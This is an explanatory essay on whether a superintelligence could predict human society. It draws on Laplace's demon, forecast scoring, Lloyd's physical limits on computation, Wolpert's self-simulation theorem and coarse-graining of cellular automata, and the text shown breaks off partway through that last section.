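# Could a superintelligence predict human society? Compact rules, exact simulation and the limits of both

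## The question and what counts as a prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object in the universe at one instant. If it could also analyse all this, he wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace included people in this, holding that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. The demon could therefore predict a vote or a quarrel as surely as an eclipse.

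Laplace's idea has come back with artificial intelligence. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, connect it with the common assumption that if the world is as predictable as he suggested, a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to exploit that regularity and excel at almost anything. Predicting human society is a hard test of that assumption.

A superintelligence might predict human society in two ways. One is exact simulation, which computes every physical detail of the world from one moment to the next and might need a computer about as large as the world. The other is to find compact rules, which are laws or formulas much shorter than the list of facts they account for, so that most of the detail can be ignored.

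Laplace's own main example took the second route. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and, after what Laplace called immense calculations, put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace considered the forecast verified by observation. Halley and Clairaut needed only a few recorded positions and the law of gravity, not knowledge of what the comet was made of. Laplace thought the same regularity "doubtless exists" in all phenomena, but that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had imagined.

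### Determined, computable, predictable

Laplace's picture runs together three properties that come apart on inspection.

- An outcome is *determined* if the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix it. For Laplace, the path of a single molecule of air is an example.
- It is *computable* if some program, given all the starting facts, would eventually produce the answer, as a program can for the millionth digit of pi.
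- It is *predictable* if someone could have the answer in advance, from information that they could actually hold. Halley's comet qualifies.

Laplace wrote that a molecule's path is as certain as a planet's orbit and that the only difference comes from our ignorance. He may be right that both are determined, though quantum mechanics casts doubt even on that. But when we try to predict the path, our ignorance is nearly all of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* goes further and says that, for finite beings inside the world, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all".

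One of the encyclopedia's examples shows why. Mary looks up on a clear night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the starlight she noticed was still outside the solar system. To be certain of her decision a month ahead, a forecaster would therefore need to know the state of everything within a light-month of her, or nearly 800 billion kilometres. Light from the edge of that region takes the whole month to arrive, so no forecaster, however intelligent, could collect all the data before Mary decided. In practice, a forecaster would replace the missing data with the compact rule that the star will shine tomorrow as it did yesterday.

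A total can be predictable even if nothing determines the individual events. Physics offers no way to predict when a particular radium atom will decay, and on the standard reading of quantum theory, nothing determines when it will. Yet half of any visible lump of radium will decay in about 1,600 years.

An outcome can also be determined without being computable. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The ball's starting position encodes the input to a computer program, the bumpers carry out the program's steps, and the ball leaves the box when the program stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that runs forever whenever the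 procedure predicts it will stop, and stops whenever the procedure predicts it will run forever. The procedure would then be wrong about that program. So no method can determine, for every arrangement of bumpers, whether the ball will come out, even with perfect knowledge of the machine and unlimited computing power.

This result has limited relevance to predicting society. Moore's machine requires a ball placed with infinite precision, which no experiment can achieve. *Physical unknowables* also points out that each step of such a system can be computable, and that uncomputability arises only for questions about unlimited stretches of time. Questions about society usually specify a date. For these, the larger problem is that a computable outcome may still be unpredictable in practice. A program that forecasts tomorrow's weather is no use if it takes a week to run or needs measurements that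 nobody has.

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the demon's power into three abilities: unlimited computing, knowledge of the true laws, and knowledge of the exact starting state. It then describes two apprentices who can compute anything but lack at least one of the other two abilities. The Senior Apprentice knows the laws but measures the starting state with small errors. In a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially, she can't say exactly what will happen, but she can still give sound probabilities.

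The Freshman Apprentice also has slightly wrong laws. He models the fish in a pond with a simple rule: if the population is now a fraction *r* of the maximum, next week it will be 4*r*(1 − *r*). His rule is never off by more than 0.005 in a single week. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 slightly different starting points forward under his rule and under the true one. After four weeks the two sets of forecasts still overlapped fairly well. After eight they were almost completely separate, and the Freshman gave high probabilities to things that did not happen. This is one pond with one chaotic equation, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises, but it shows that a compact rule can be very nearly right and still give forecasts that are worse than having none.

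### Exact events, probabilities and totals

Some social predictions are far harder than others. Predictions of exact events, such as who will say what in a parliamentary debate on a given day next spring, are among the hardest. Each remark depends on who attends, who speaks first, what someone read that morning, and the chain of earlier events behind each of these. Laplace wrote that in the moral sciences each inference follows from the last only with some probability, so the chance of error grows with the length of the chain. His example was a story that passes through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten. The chance that it arrives intact is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or less than one in eight.

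Giving an event a probability is a weaker claim than saying whether it will happen. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election claims that candidates in such a position win about seven times in ten, and one defeat does not refute that. The probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Laplace imagined three urns, one filled with black balls and two with white. Someone who knows only this should give a one-in-three chance that a ball drawn from the third urn will be black. If they learn that the first urn holds white balls, they should raise the chance to one in two, and if they learn that the second does too, they can be certain, even though the urns have not changed.

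Such a forecast also needs a question with a definite answer. A good example, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), is whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The AI forecasters had to answer using only what was public on 1 July. By then the quarter was over and past events had largely settled the figure, but the statistics office did not publish it until 13 August.

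Totals are often easier still to predict. If ten million women in a country each have an independent 6% chance of having a baby next year, the expected number of births is 600,000. The typical random deviation is √(10,000,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 750, roughly an eighth of one per cent. We can forecast the total this closely without knowing which women will have babies. The weak point is the assumption of independence. A recession or a new family policy shifts everyone's chances together, and those shifts do not cancel out. If the true rate turns out to be 5.7%, the forecast misses by 30,000, forty times the typical random deviation.

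Braverman (2012) proved a similar result about mathematical systems in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*. A little random noise makes the short run harder to predict, but it can make uncomputable long-run statistics computable. Heninger and Johnson caution that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, so even the averages cannot be predicted.

The ranking is a tendency with many exceptions. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) cites a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited place 70% of the time. A prediction that one person will be in her usual place at a given moment is therefore usually right. The 2008 financial crisis showed up in every national total, yet Hofman and colleagues list it among the events that people regard as impossible to predict in any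 meaningful way.

### How to score a prediction

The Brier score, a measure of how accurate probability forecasts are, comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The final score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

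The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event really has a chance *q* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term vanishes only when the forecaster reports the true chance. The second doesn't depend on the forecast. It is 0.16 for an event with an 80% chance, so even an ideal forecaster who knows that chance and nothing more will average 0.16 on such events. A poor Brier score may therefore mean a poor forecaster or a hard set of questions. Because squared probabilities are hard to read, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) converts the score to a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. On this index, always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

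A common measure for forecasts of quantities, such as incomes or box-office takings, is explained variance, written R². Suppose three films earn 2, 4 and 6 million dollars. Guessing the average, 4, for every film gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, a total of 8. Forecasting 3, 4 and 5 gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. This forecast removes three-quarters of the error, so its R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and a forecast no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0.

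All these numbers need to be compared with a simple baseline. A program that finds Jane 72% of the time is only slightly better than always guessing "her usual spot", which is right 70% of the time. Baselines matter even more for rare events. If a kind of coup happens in 2% of countries each year, a constant forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of about 0.02. That is much better than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%, but the forecast doesn't show which countries are most at risk. Wang and colleagues report their results against a baseline, and their best AI agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant answer of 50%.

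The choice of measure can also change how accurate predictions seem. Hofman and colleagues used one model to predict how widely a month of Twitter posts would spread, based on each author's past success. Depending on the measure and on which posts they counted, a researcher could have called the predictions "extremely accurate" or reported that 60% of the variance remained unexplained.

### Superintelligence

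A superintelligence is a system with far more cognitive ability than any human, but still bound by the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson consider the extreme case, a system with any amount of computing power, memory and bandwidth. This case is useful because if such a system can't predict something, then nothing weaker can, including people and present-day AI. A superintelligence might discover new physics, but *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reasonably argues that this very likely would not overturn the laws already known.

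The inference from stronger to weaker holds only if both have the same information. In Laplace's example, a child and a superintelligence with no clue about which of three urns holds the black balls should both give each urn a one in three chance, and a child who looks inside will do better than either. Intelligence can help a system choose what to observe and infer more from it, but the system still has to make the observations. In the terms that Frigg and colleagues use, a superintelligence would be somewhere between the two apprentices, because it would come close to the demon in computing and might improve greatly on human knowledge of the laws, but would have to measure the starting state with instruments like everyone else.

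The sociologist Matt Salganik would rather drop Laplace's demon. In *Pre-read for Monday, April 15, Killing Laplace’s Demon* (2024), he argues that we are so far from having perfect data, perfect laws and infinite computing that the thought experiment teaches the wrong intuition about predictability. He is probably right about what social scientists can hope for, but the demon is still a useful checklist for a machine that might gain one of the three abilities without the others.

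Limits on human prediction carry over to a superintelligence much less reliably. Clairaut's immense calculations are now trivial for a computer, and a person who forecasts an election badly may simply have read too little or made an arithmetic error. To show that a superintelligence would fail too, we have to trace the failure to something that more thinking cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody can make. Even then, the limit applies to a particular prediction and may leave the machine with a large advantage elsewhere. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued against Heninger and Johnson that a system can fall well short of omniscience and still greatly exceed human ability, and that a sensible user would ask it for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events.

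## Simulating the whole universe exactly

Exact simulation would make a theory of society unnecessary, because a machine that simulated every particle on Earth would also simulate its voters, markets and wars, whether or not anyone understood them. Seth Lloyd, a quantum computing researcher at MIT, calculated how much computing it would take to simulate the whole universe, using little more than a few constants of physics.

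### Energy limits speed, and entropy limits memory

A computer performs an elementary operation when part of it changes from one state to a fully distinguishable one, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, sets a minimum time for this change. A system whose average energy is *E* joules above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

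*Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces the short proof. A quantum state is a mixture of components with definite energies *E*ₙ, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state now and the state at time *t* starts at 1 and must fall to 0 before the two are fully distinguishable. At that point the averages of cos(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ) and sin(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ) over the mixture are both zero. For any *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Averaging this inequality over the mixture, with *x* = *E*ₙ*t*/ħ, gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ, where *E* is the average energy, so *t* must be at least πħ/2*E*.

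A system can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that uses all the energy in its mass to compute. That energy, *mc*², is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among *N* processors does not raise the total, because each runs *N* times more slowly. Real laptops are far slower than the limit, partly because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and partly because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers do reach the limit if *E* counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out the operations.

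The limit on memory comes from counting states. A system with eight distinguishable states can store three bits, and one with *N* states can store log₂ *N*. In physical units, the largest entropy the system could have is *S* = *k* ln *N*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the most it can store is *S*/(*k* ln 2) bits.

### 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extended these limits to everything whose light could have reached us since the big bang. The calculation for speed uses his round figures and has four steps.

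1. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, or 3.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds. In that time light travels about 9.5 × 10²⁵ metres, and the cube of that distance gives a volume of about 8.5 × 10⁷⁷ cubic metres.
2. The average density is about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre. The mass is then 8.5 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, and the energy *mc*² is 7.6 × 10⁶⁷ joules.
3. Dividing by ħ gives about 7 × 10¹⁰¹ operations a second.
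4. Multiplying by the age of the universe gives about 2 × 10¹¹⁹ operations in all.

Lloyd ignores factors such as 2/π and the expansion of space, and gives the answer as 10¹²⁰. The formula is ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ, where ρ is the density of the universe and *t* is its age. Because the age is raised to the fourth power, using the modern figure of 13.8 billion years increases the unrounded total to about 8 × 10¹¹⁹.

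To estimate the universe's memory, Lloyd imagines turning all its matter into radiation, which would maximise its entropy. Spread evenly, the energy comes to 9 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per cubic metre, the same as radiation at about 19 kelvin. Such radiation can hold about 7 × 10¹¹ bits per cubic metre, so the whole volume can hold 6 × 10⁸⁹, or roughly 10⁹⁰ bits. If the gravitational field can also store information, the limit depends on the region's surface area divided by the square of the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres), and Lloyd's total rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits. He warns that a proper count must wait for a quantum theory of gravity.

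Physicists have argued both that the speed limit can be beaten and that it is too generous. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that energy alone does not cap computing speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem restricts only how fast a system passes between fully distinct states. Jordan's design spreads a quantum wave across many successive steps of a calculation, so that each state overlaps heavily with the next. The machine can then perform any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinct states. Jordan argues that a firm limit also requires assuming limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can send it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* finds limits for a one-kilogram computer that are tighter than Lloyd's by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion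 for serial computing. So 10¹²⁰ operations is a reasonable estimate rather than a settled ceiling. Neither argument loosens the limit on memory, which matters more for what follows.

### Why the computer would have to be as large as the universe

Lloyd's figures are an upper bound on what the universe can have computed so far and a lower bound on what a quantum computer would need to simulate it directly. The upper bound holds because even if someone had organised all the universe's matter into one computer at the start, that computer could not have done more. The lower bound holds because a quantum computer can simulate any physical system using as many independently varying parts as the system has, but no fewer. If the computer had fewer states than the world, two different states of the world would have to share one state of the computer, and the simulation could not distinguish them.

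Together, these bounds rule out predicting the universe by simulating it exactly. An exact simulation needs at least 10⁹⁰ bits, and storing them takes every particle in the universe. A computer built from half the universe would have about half the memory it needed. Even a computer built from the whole universe could not predict events, because it would have to perform as many operations as the universe does, at the same maximum rate. It would reach each event no sooner than the event happened.

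This rules out exact simulation of the universe from inside it, even for a superintelligence. But the argument applies only to simulations that keep every detail, not to coarse-graining, which replaces the detail with a few summary quantities.

The same distinction arises in the debate over the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used the link between information and energy to argue that this is nearly impossible. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* replies that he showed only that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the hypothesis does not require it to. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) had already concluded from Lloyd's limits that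 even a very advanced civilisation could not recreate every physical event in its past, so a realistic simulation of its ancestors would have to be an efficient approximation.

### Simulating society takes far less

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. At the physical limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second per kilogram, a computer of that mass could perform up to about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁵ for eight billion brains. The limit for the Earth-mass computer is therefore more than 10⁵⁰ times the estimate for all human brains combined.

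Nobody knows how to turn a planet's whole mass into a computer, so this comparison overestimates the computer's power. A more realistic design stores each bit in an atomic nucleus. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives a limit of 10³⁹ operations a second for a machine with about 10²⁵ nuclei, which would weigh less than a kilogram if they were carbon. That is still 10¹⁴ times the total for every living brain.

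The brain figure depends on a rough guess about how much signalling between neurons matters for thought, and it could be wrong by several powers of ten. But even if each brain needed a billion times more, the total would be about 10³⁴, still well within the capacity of the machine made of nuclei. Adding crops, viruses, roads and weather at a similar level of detail would not change the conclusion. Lloyd's argument shows that nobody can simulate the universe atom by atom, but it gives almost no reason to think that a coarser simulation of society is impossible.

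Even with enough operations available, simulating society requires knowing which ones to perform. A machine that ran eight billion generic brains at full speed would predict nothing about the people who actually exist. Predicting their behavior would require knowing how each person differs from the others, and whether the details left out of the simulation would have changed the result.

### Recording the starting state

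An exact simulation must also start from an exact record of the world at some moment. For the whole universe, that record takes 10⁹⁰ bits, so it would fill all the available memory before the calculation began. As with Mary and her star, the data can't arrive faster than light, so collecting it from the whole universe would take about ten billion years.

The delay is a small fraction of a second on the scale of the Earth, but there are other difficulties. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally disturbs it and reveals only part of it. It therefore seems that no intelligence could make an exact quantum record of even one living brain. A coarse simulation needs much less, perhaps the strengths of the connections between neurons, but these differ from person to person and change as people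 learn.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

A machine inside the universe has a further problem, because to simulate everything it must also simulate itself simulating everything, and so on, apparently without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) treats this as a constraint on accurate simulation, because once a simulated species builds computers that run simulations, the outermost computer must supply the resources for all the nested simulations.

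Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that, despite the regress, a universe can under certain assumptions contain a computer that correctly works out the state of that entire universe at a chosen moment, including the computer's own state. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in December 2025.

The proof relies on a result from the 1930s, Kleene's second recursion theorem, which shows how a program can make use of its own complete text. It might seem that the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. An instruction in English shows the way round this:

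> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out all of it, including the quotation, even though it contains a copy of only part of its text, along with directions for producing the rest.

Kleene's theorem makes the trick general. Suppose a computable task *Q*(*x*, *e*) uses some data *x* and the text of a program *e*. The theorem guarantees that, for some choice of *e*, running *e* on *x* produces *Q*(*x*, *e*), so the program can use its own text. To find this program, we number every program and define *S*(*t*) as the program that takes *x* and runs program *t* on the pair (*t*, *x*). Some program *k* takes a pair (*t*, *x*) and computes *Q*(*x*, *S*(*t*)). We choose *e* to be *S*(*k*). Running *e* on *x* then means running *k* on (*k*, *x*), which gives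 *Q*(*x*, *S*(*k*)), and that is *Q*(*x*, *e*).

In Wolpert's setup, the computer's task is to compute how the universe evolves. The laws of nature determine the state of everything at a later time from the starting state of the computer's surroundings and the program loaded on it. By Kleene's theorem, some program computes this later state for the same universe it runs in.

The result depends on several assumptions:

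- The universe is deterministic and moves in discrete steps of time.
- An ordinary computer program could calculate how it evolves.
- It contains a computer that can run any program and can read in the exact starting state of its surroundings.
- Those surroundings have a finite number of possible states.
- The computer can extend its memory by any finite amount, as many times as it needs.

Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions, and he leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem prevents self-simulation at the quantum level. His work offers no experimental tests or predictions, as the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) acknowledges.

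One of Wolpert's examples makes the result easier to understand. A computer reads in the state of its surroundings, cuts itself off from them, and only counts until the chosen moment. Its own state at that moment is easy to work out because it has only been counting. Afterwards it calculates the state of its surroundings at that moment and adds this to its memory. It then holds a correct description of the whole universe at that moment, including itself. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating and gives a version in which the computer keeps calculating throughout, but the counting version also satisfies the theorem.

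In both versions the computer finishes after the moment it is simulating, and Wolpert proves that this is unavoidable. Suppose it finished at or before that moment. Its memory at that moment would have to contain a full description of both its surroundings and the memory itself. The memory's contents would then be longer than themselves, which is impossible. However fast the computer is, it can describe the complete state of its universe only after that state has passed, so it can use self-simulation only to reconstruct the past. The proof does not cover predictions about only part of the universe, for which Wolpert has proved separate theorems.

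The paper lists as open problems how much later the answer arrives and how the time and memory required grow with the size of the surroundings. But the computer needs at least enough memory to hold a full description of the surroundings, because its output includes one. In the counting example it ends up holding two such descriptions, one of the starting state and one of the later state, so it needs about twice as much.

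This is why the theorem does not conflict with Lloyd's bounds. Wolpert shows that a computer can simulate itself without contradiction if its memory can grow without limit, while Lloyd calculates the fixed amount of information that the matter in our universe can store. Taken together, these results mean that a computer in our universe could simulate itself exactly only if it accounted for at least half of the universe's memory. It would also have to wait until the events were over.

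### The argument that no algorithm could do it

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, concluding that no algorithm could simulate the universe, however large the computer. If this were true, our universe would not meet Wolpert's second assumption, so his theorem would not apply to it.

Faizal and colleagues begin by treating a final theory of physics as a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. Faizal and colleagues add two related results. Alfred Tarski showed that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin found a limit on what it can prove about complexity. They argue that some of the unprovable truths are physical facts,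 such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that any simulation would miss these facts because it follows an algorithm, and so the universe "is definitely not a simulation".

The main flaw in this argument is that simulating a system does not require proving anything about it. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule turns each square of a grid on or off at every step, depending on its neighbours. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a cheap computer can run the game perfectly, because it only has to apply the rule at each step. Undecidability would block a simulation of the universe only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and Redden points out that there is no evidence that it does. A commenter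 in the forum discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* made the same objection, that the argument would equally rule out simulating the Game of Life.

In physics, too, a property can be decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle it, but unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) concerns one such property of quantum systems.

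Faizal and colleagues cite real undecidability results from physics, including one about whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. But, like the puzzle of Moore's pinball machine, these results concern idealised systems of unlimited size or behaviour over unlimited time. Wolpert notes that no experiment could measure the properties that work of this kind describes.

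They also misapply Chaitin's theorem. Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove, of any particular string of digits, that its complexity is above a certain level. They take this to mean that any statement above a certain complexity is undecidable. But if *x* is a random number a billion digits long, the statement "*x* = *x*" is extremely complex and trivially provable.

The last part of the argument depends on a claim by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm can reach. Faizal and colleagues take this as support for a non-algorithmic layer of reality. Few logicians accept the claim. To know that a system's unprovable Gödel statement is true, a mathematician must first know that the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that.

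So the case against exact simulation rests on limits of memory, measurement and time, not on logic. Even if Faizal and colleagues were right, a simulation would miss only facts like the microscopic states of black holes, which neither an election forecast nor a weather forecast needs.

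## Planets, gases and cellular automata: when compact rules shorten the work

A compact rule can show which details a coarse simulation may leave out, as Newton's law did for Halley's comet. Such a rule sometimes gives the answer in one line, but in other cases it saves no work, because a computer can do no better than apply it over and over, as nature does.

### Symmetry gives the answer without the path

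A symmetry is a change that leaves the relevant behaviour of a system the same. For example, the laws of motion work the same way on Tuesday as they did on Monday. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, in the standard formulation of mechanics, this symmetry implies that energy is conserved.

Suppose a child of mass *m* starts from rest at the top of a frictionless slide of height *h*. The height gives her an energy of *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At the bottom all of this has become energy of motion, ½*mv*². Setting the two equal and cancelling the mass gives

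*v* = √(2*gh*).

From a height of 5 metres, she reaches 9.9 metres a second whether the slide is straight, curved or bumpy. A step-by-step simulation would need the slide's exact shape and perhaps thousands of small time steps to get the same number.

The shape does affect how long the descent takes. From that height, a straight slide at 30 degrees takes 2.0 seconds, while a vertical drop takes 1.0. Energy conservation gives the final speed in both cases but not the time.

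For a planet circling a star, symmetry helps with the time as well. Gravity pulls equally hard in every direction from the star, and this symmetry implies that the line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Johannes Kepler turned the equal-area rule into an equation for the planet's position:

*E* − *e* sin *E* = 2π*t*/*T*.

Here *t* is the time since the planet was last closest to the star, *T* is the length of its year, and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. The angle *E* determines the planet's position. To solve the equation for the Earth, we can guess a value of *E*, use it to calculate *e* sin *E*, add this to the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeat. Each repetition divides the error by about sixty. Finding the Earth's position a million years ahead takes no more repetitions than finding its position a week ahead, because we can subtract the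 completed orbits first.

The formula doesn't correct measurement errors. If an astronomer's value for *T* is wrong by one part in a billion, the prediction will be off by a thousandth of an orbit after a million orbits. The formula also covers only two bodies, and no comparably simple formula covers three in general, which is why Clairaut's calculations were so long.

### A gas is simple in total and chaotic in detail

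A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, each of which collides billions of times a second. The physicist Didier Sornette and the neurologist Ivan Osorio use air as an example in a chapter on predicting epileptic seizures. As Sornette and Osorio (2010) write in *Prediction*, each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet a short law describes the gas as a whole:

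*pV* = *nRT*.

The ideal gas law, *p* = *nRT*/*V*, gives the pressure *p* of a gas from its volume *V*, its temperature *T* and the amount of gas *n* in moles. A mole is 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, and *R* is a constant, 8.314. A cubic metre of gas containing 41.5 moles at 293 kelvin (20°C) has a pressure of 41.5 × 8.314 × 293, or about 101,000 pascals, which is normal atmospheric pressure. Recording the position and velocity of every molecule would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ numbers, but the law gives the pressure from just three.

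The derivation shows how the law can leave out so much detail. A molecule of mass *m* bouncing at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart hits each wall every 2*L*/*v* seconds. Each hit delivers a momentum of 2*mv*, so the average force on each wall is *mv*²/*L*. Adding up the forces from *N* molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩/*V*, where ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average squared speed in that direction. Temperature is proportional to this average, with *m*⟨*v*²⟩ = *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. So *pV* = *NkT*, which is the gas law with molecules counted singly instead of in moles. Collisions between molecules redistribute momentum but don't change the total.

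Symmetry again makes this possible. Swapping any two molecules of the same kind leaves the pressure unchanged, so we never need to know which molecule is where. The large number of molecules also makes the average reliable, because random deviations from it shrink as 1/√*N*, which here is about two parts in ten trillion.

The gas law is an approximation, and Sornette and Osorio mention van der Waals' equation as a more precise alternative. The gas law also describes only the overall properties of a settled gas, so it can't be used to predict where a particular speck of dust will drift.

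### A tiny rule that may allow no shortcut

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that change step by step, all under the same local rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row and each is either black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began running all of them on a computer in 1981. He numbered each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number.

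| Left, centre and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell next, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. From a single black cell, the pattern grows to the left as 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111. After many steps, small structures move across a regular background and collide. These collisions can carry out calculations, and Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, rule 110 can run any computer program.

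Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its exact result faster than by running every step. In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi explains the idea with a reducible process. One bacterium splits into two, each of those splits again, and so on for *n* generations. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 generations. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 64 doublings. A third program reaches 2⁶⁴ by squaring six times (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on), without working out most of the generations in between.

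We have good reason to doubt that such a jump exists for rule 110. A method that greatly shortened the work for every starting row would also greatly shorten every computer program, and computer scientists have proved that some programs cannot be shortened this way. There is also no method that can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear, for the same reason as with Moore's pinball machine.

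Wolfram sorted the 256 rules into four classes: those that settle down, those that repeat, those that look random, and those, like rule 110, that mix order with randomness. He conjectured that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible, but this is hard to prove. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about rule 30, which looks random. One was whether the column of cells below the first black cell ever starts repeating. He knew from running the rule that it doesn't within a billion steps, but he had no proof that it never would. Another question, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, was whether finding the *n*th cell of that column takes an effort at least proportional to *n*. This is close to asking whether rule 30 is irreducible.

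### Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiment

The gas law suggests that we can get around irreducibility by not trying to predict every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, a form of coarse-graining. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the symbols without using the original cells.

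For a coarse-graining to count as a success, two procedures had to give the same result from every possible starting row:

- run the original rule for *N* steps, then summarise the blocks;
- summarise the blocks at the start, then run the new rule for one step.

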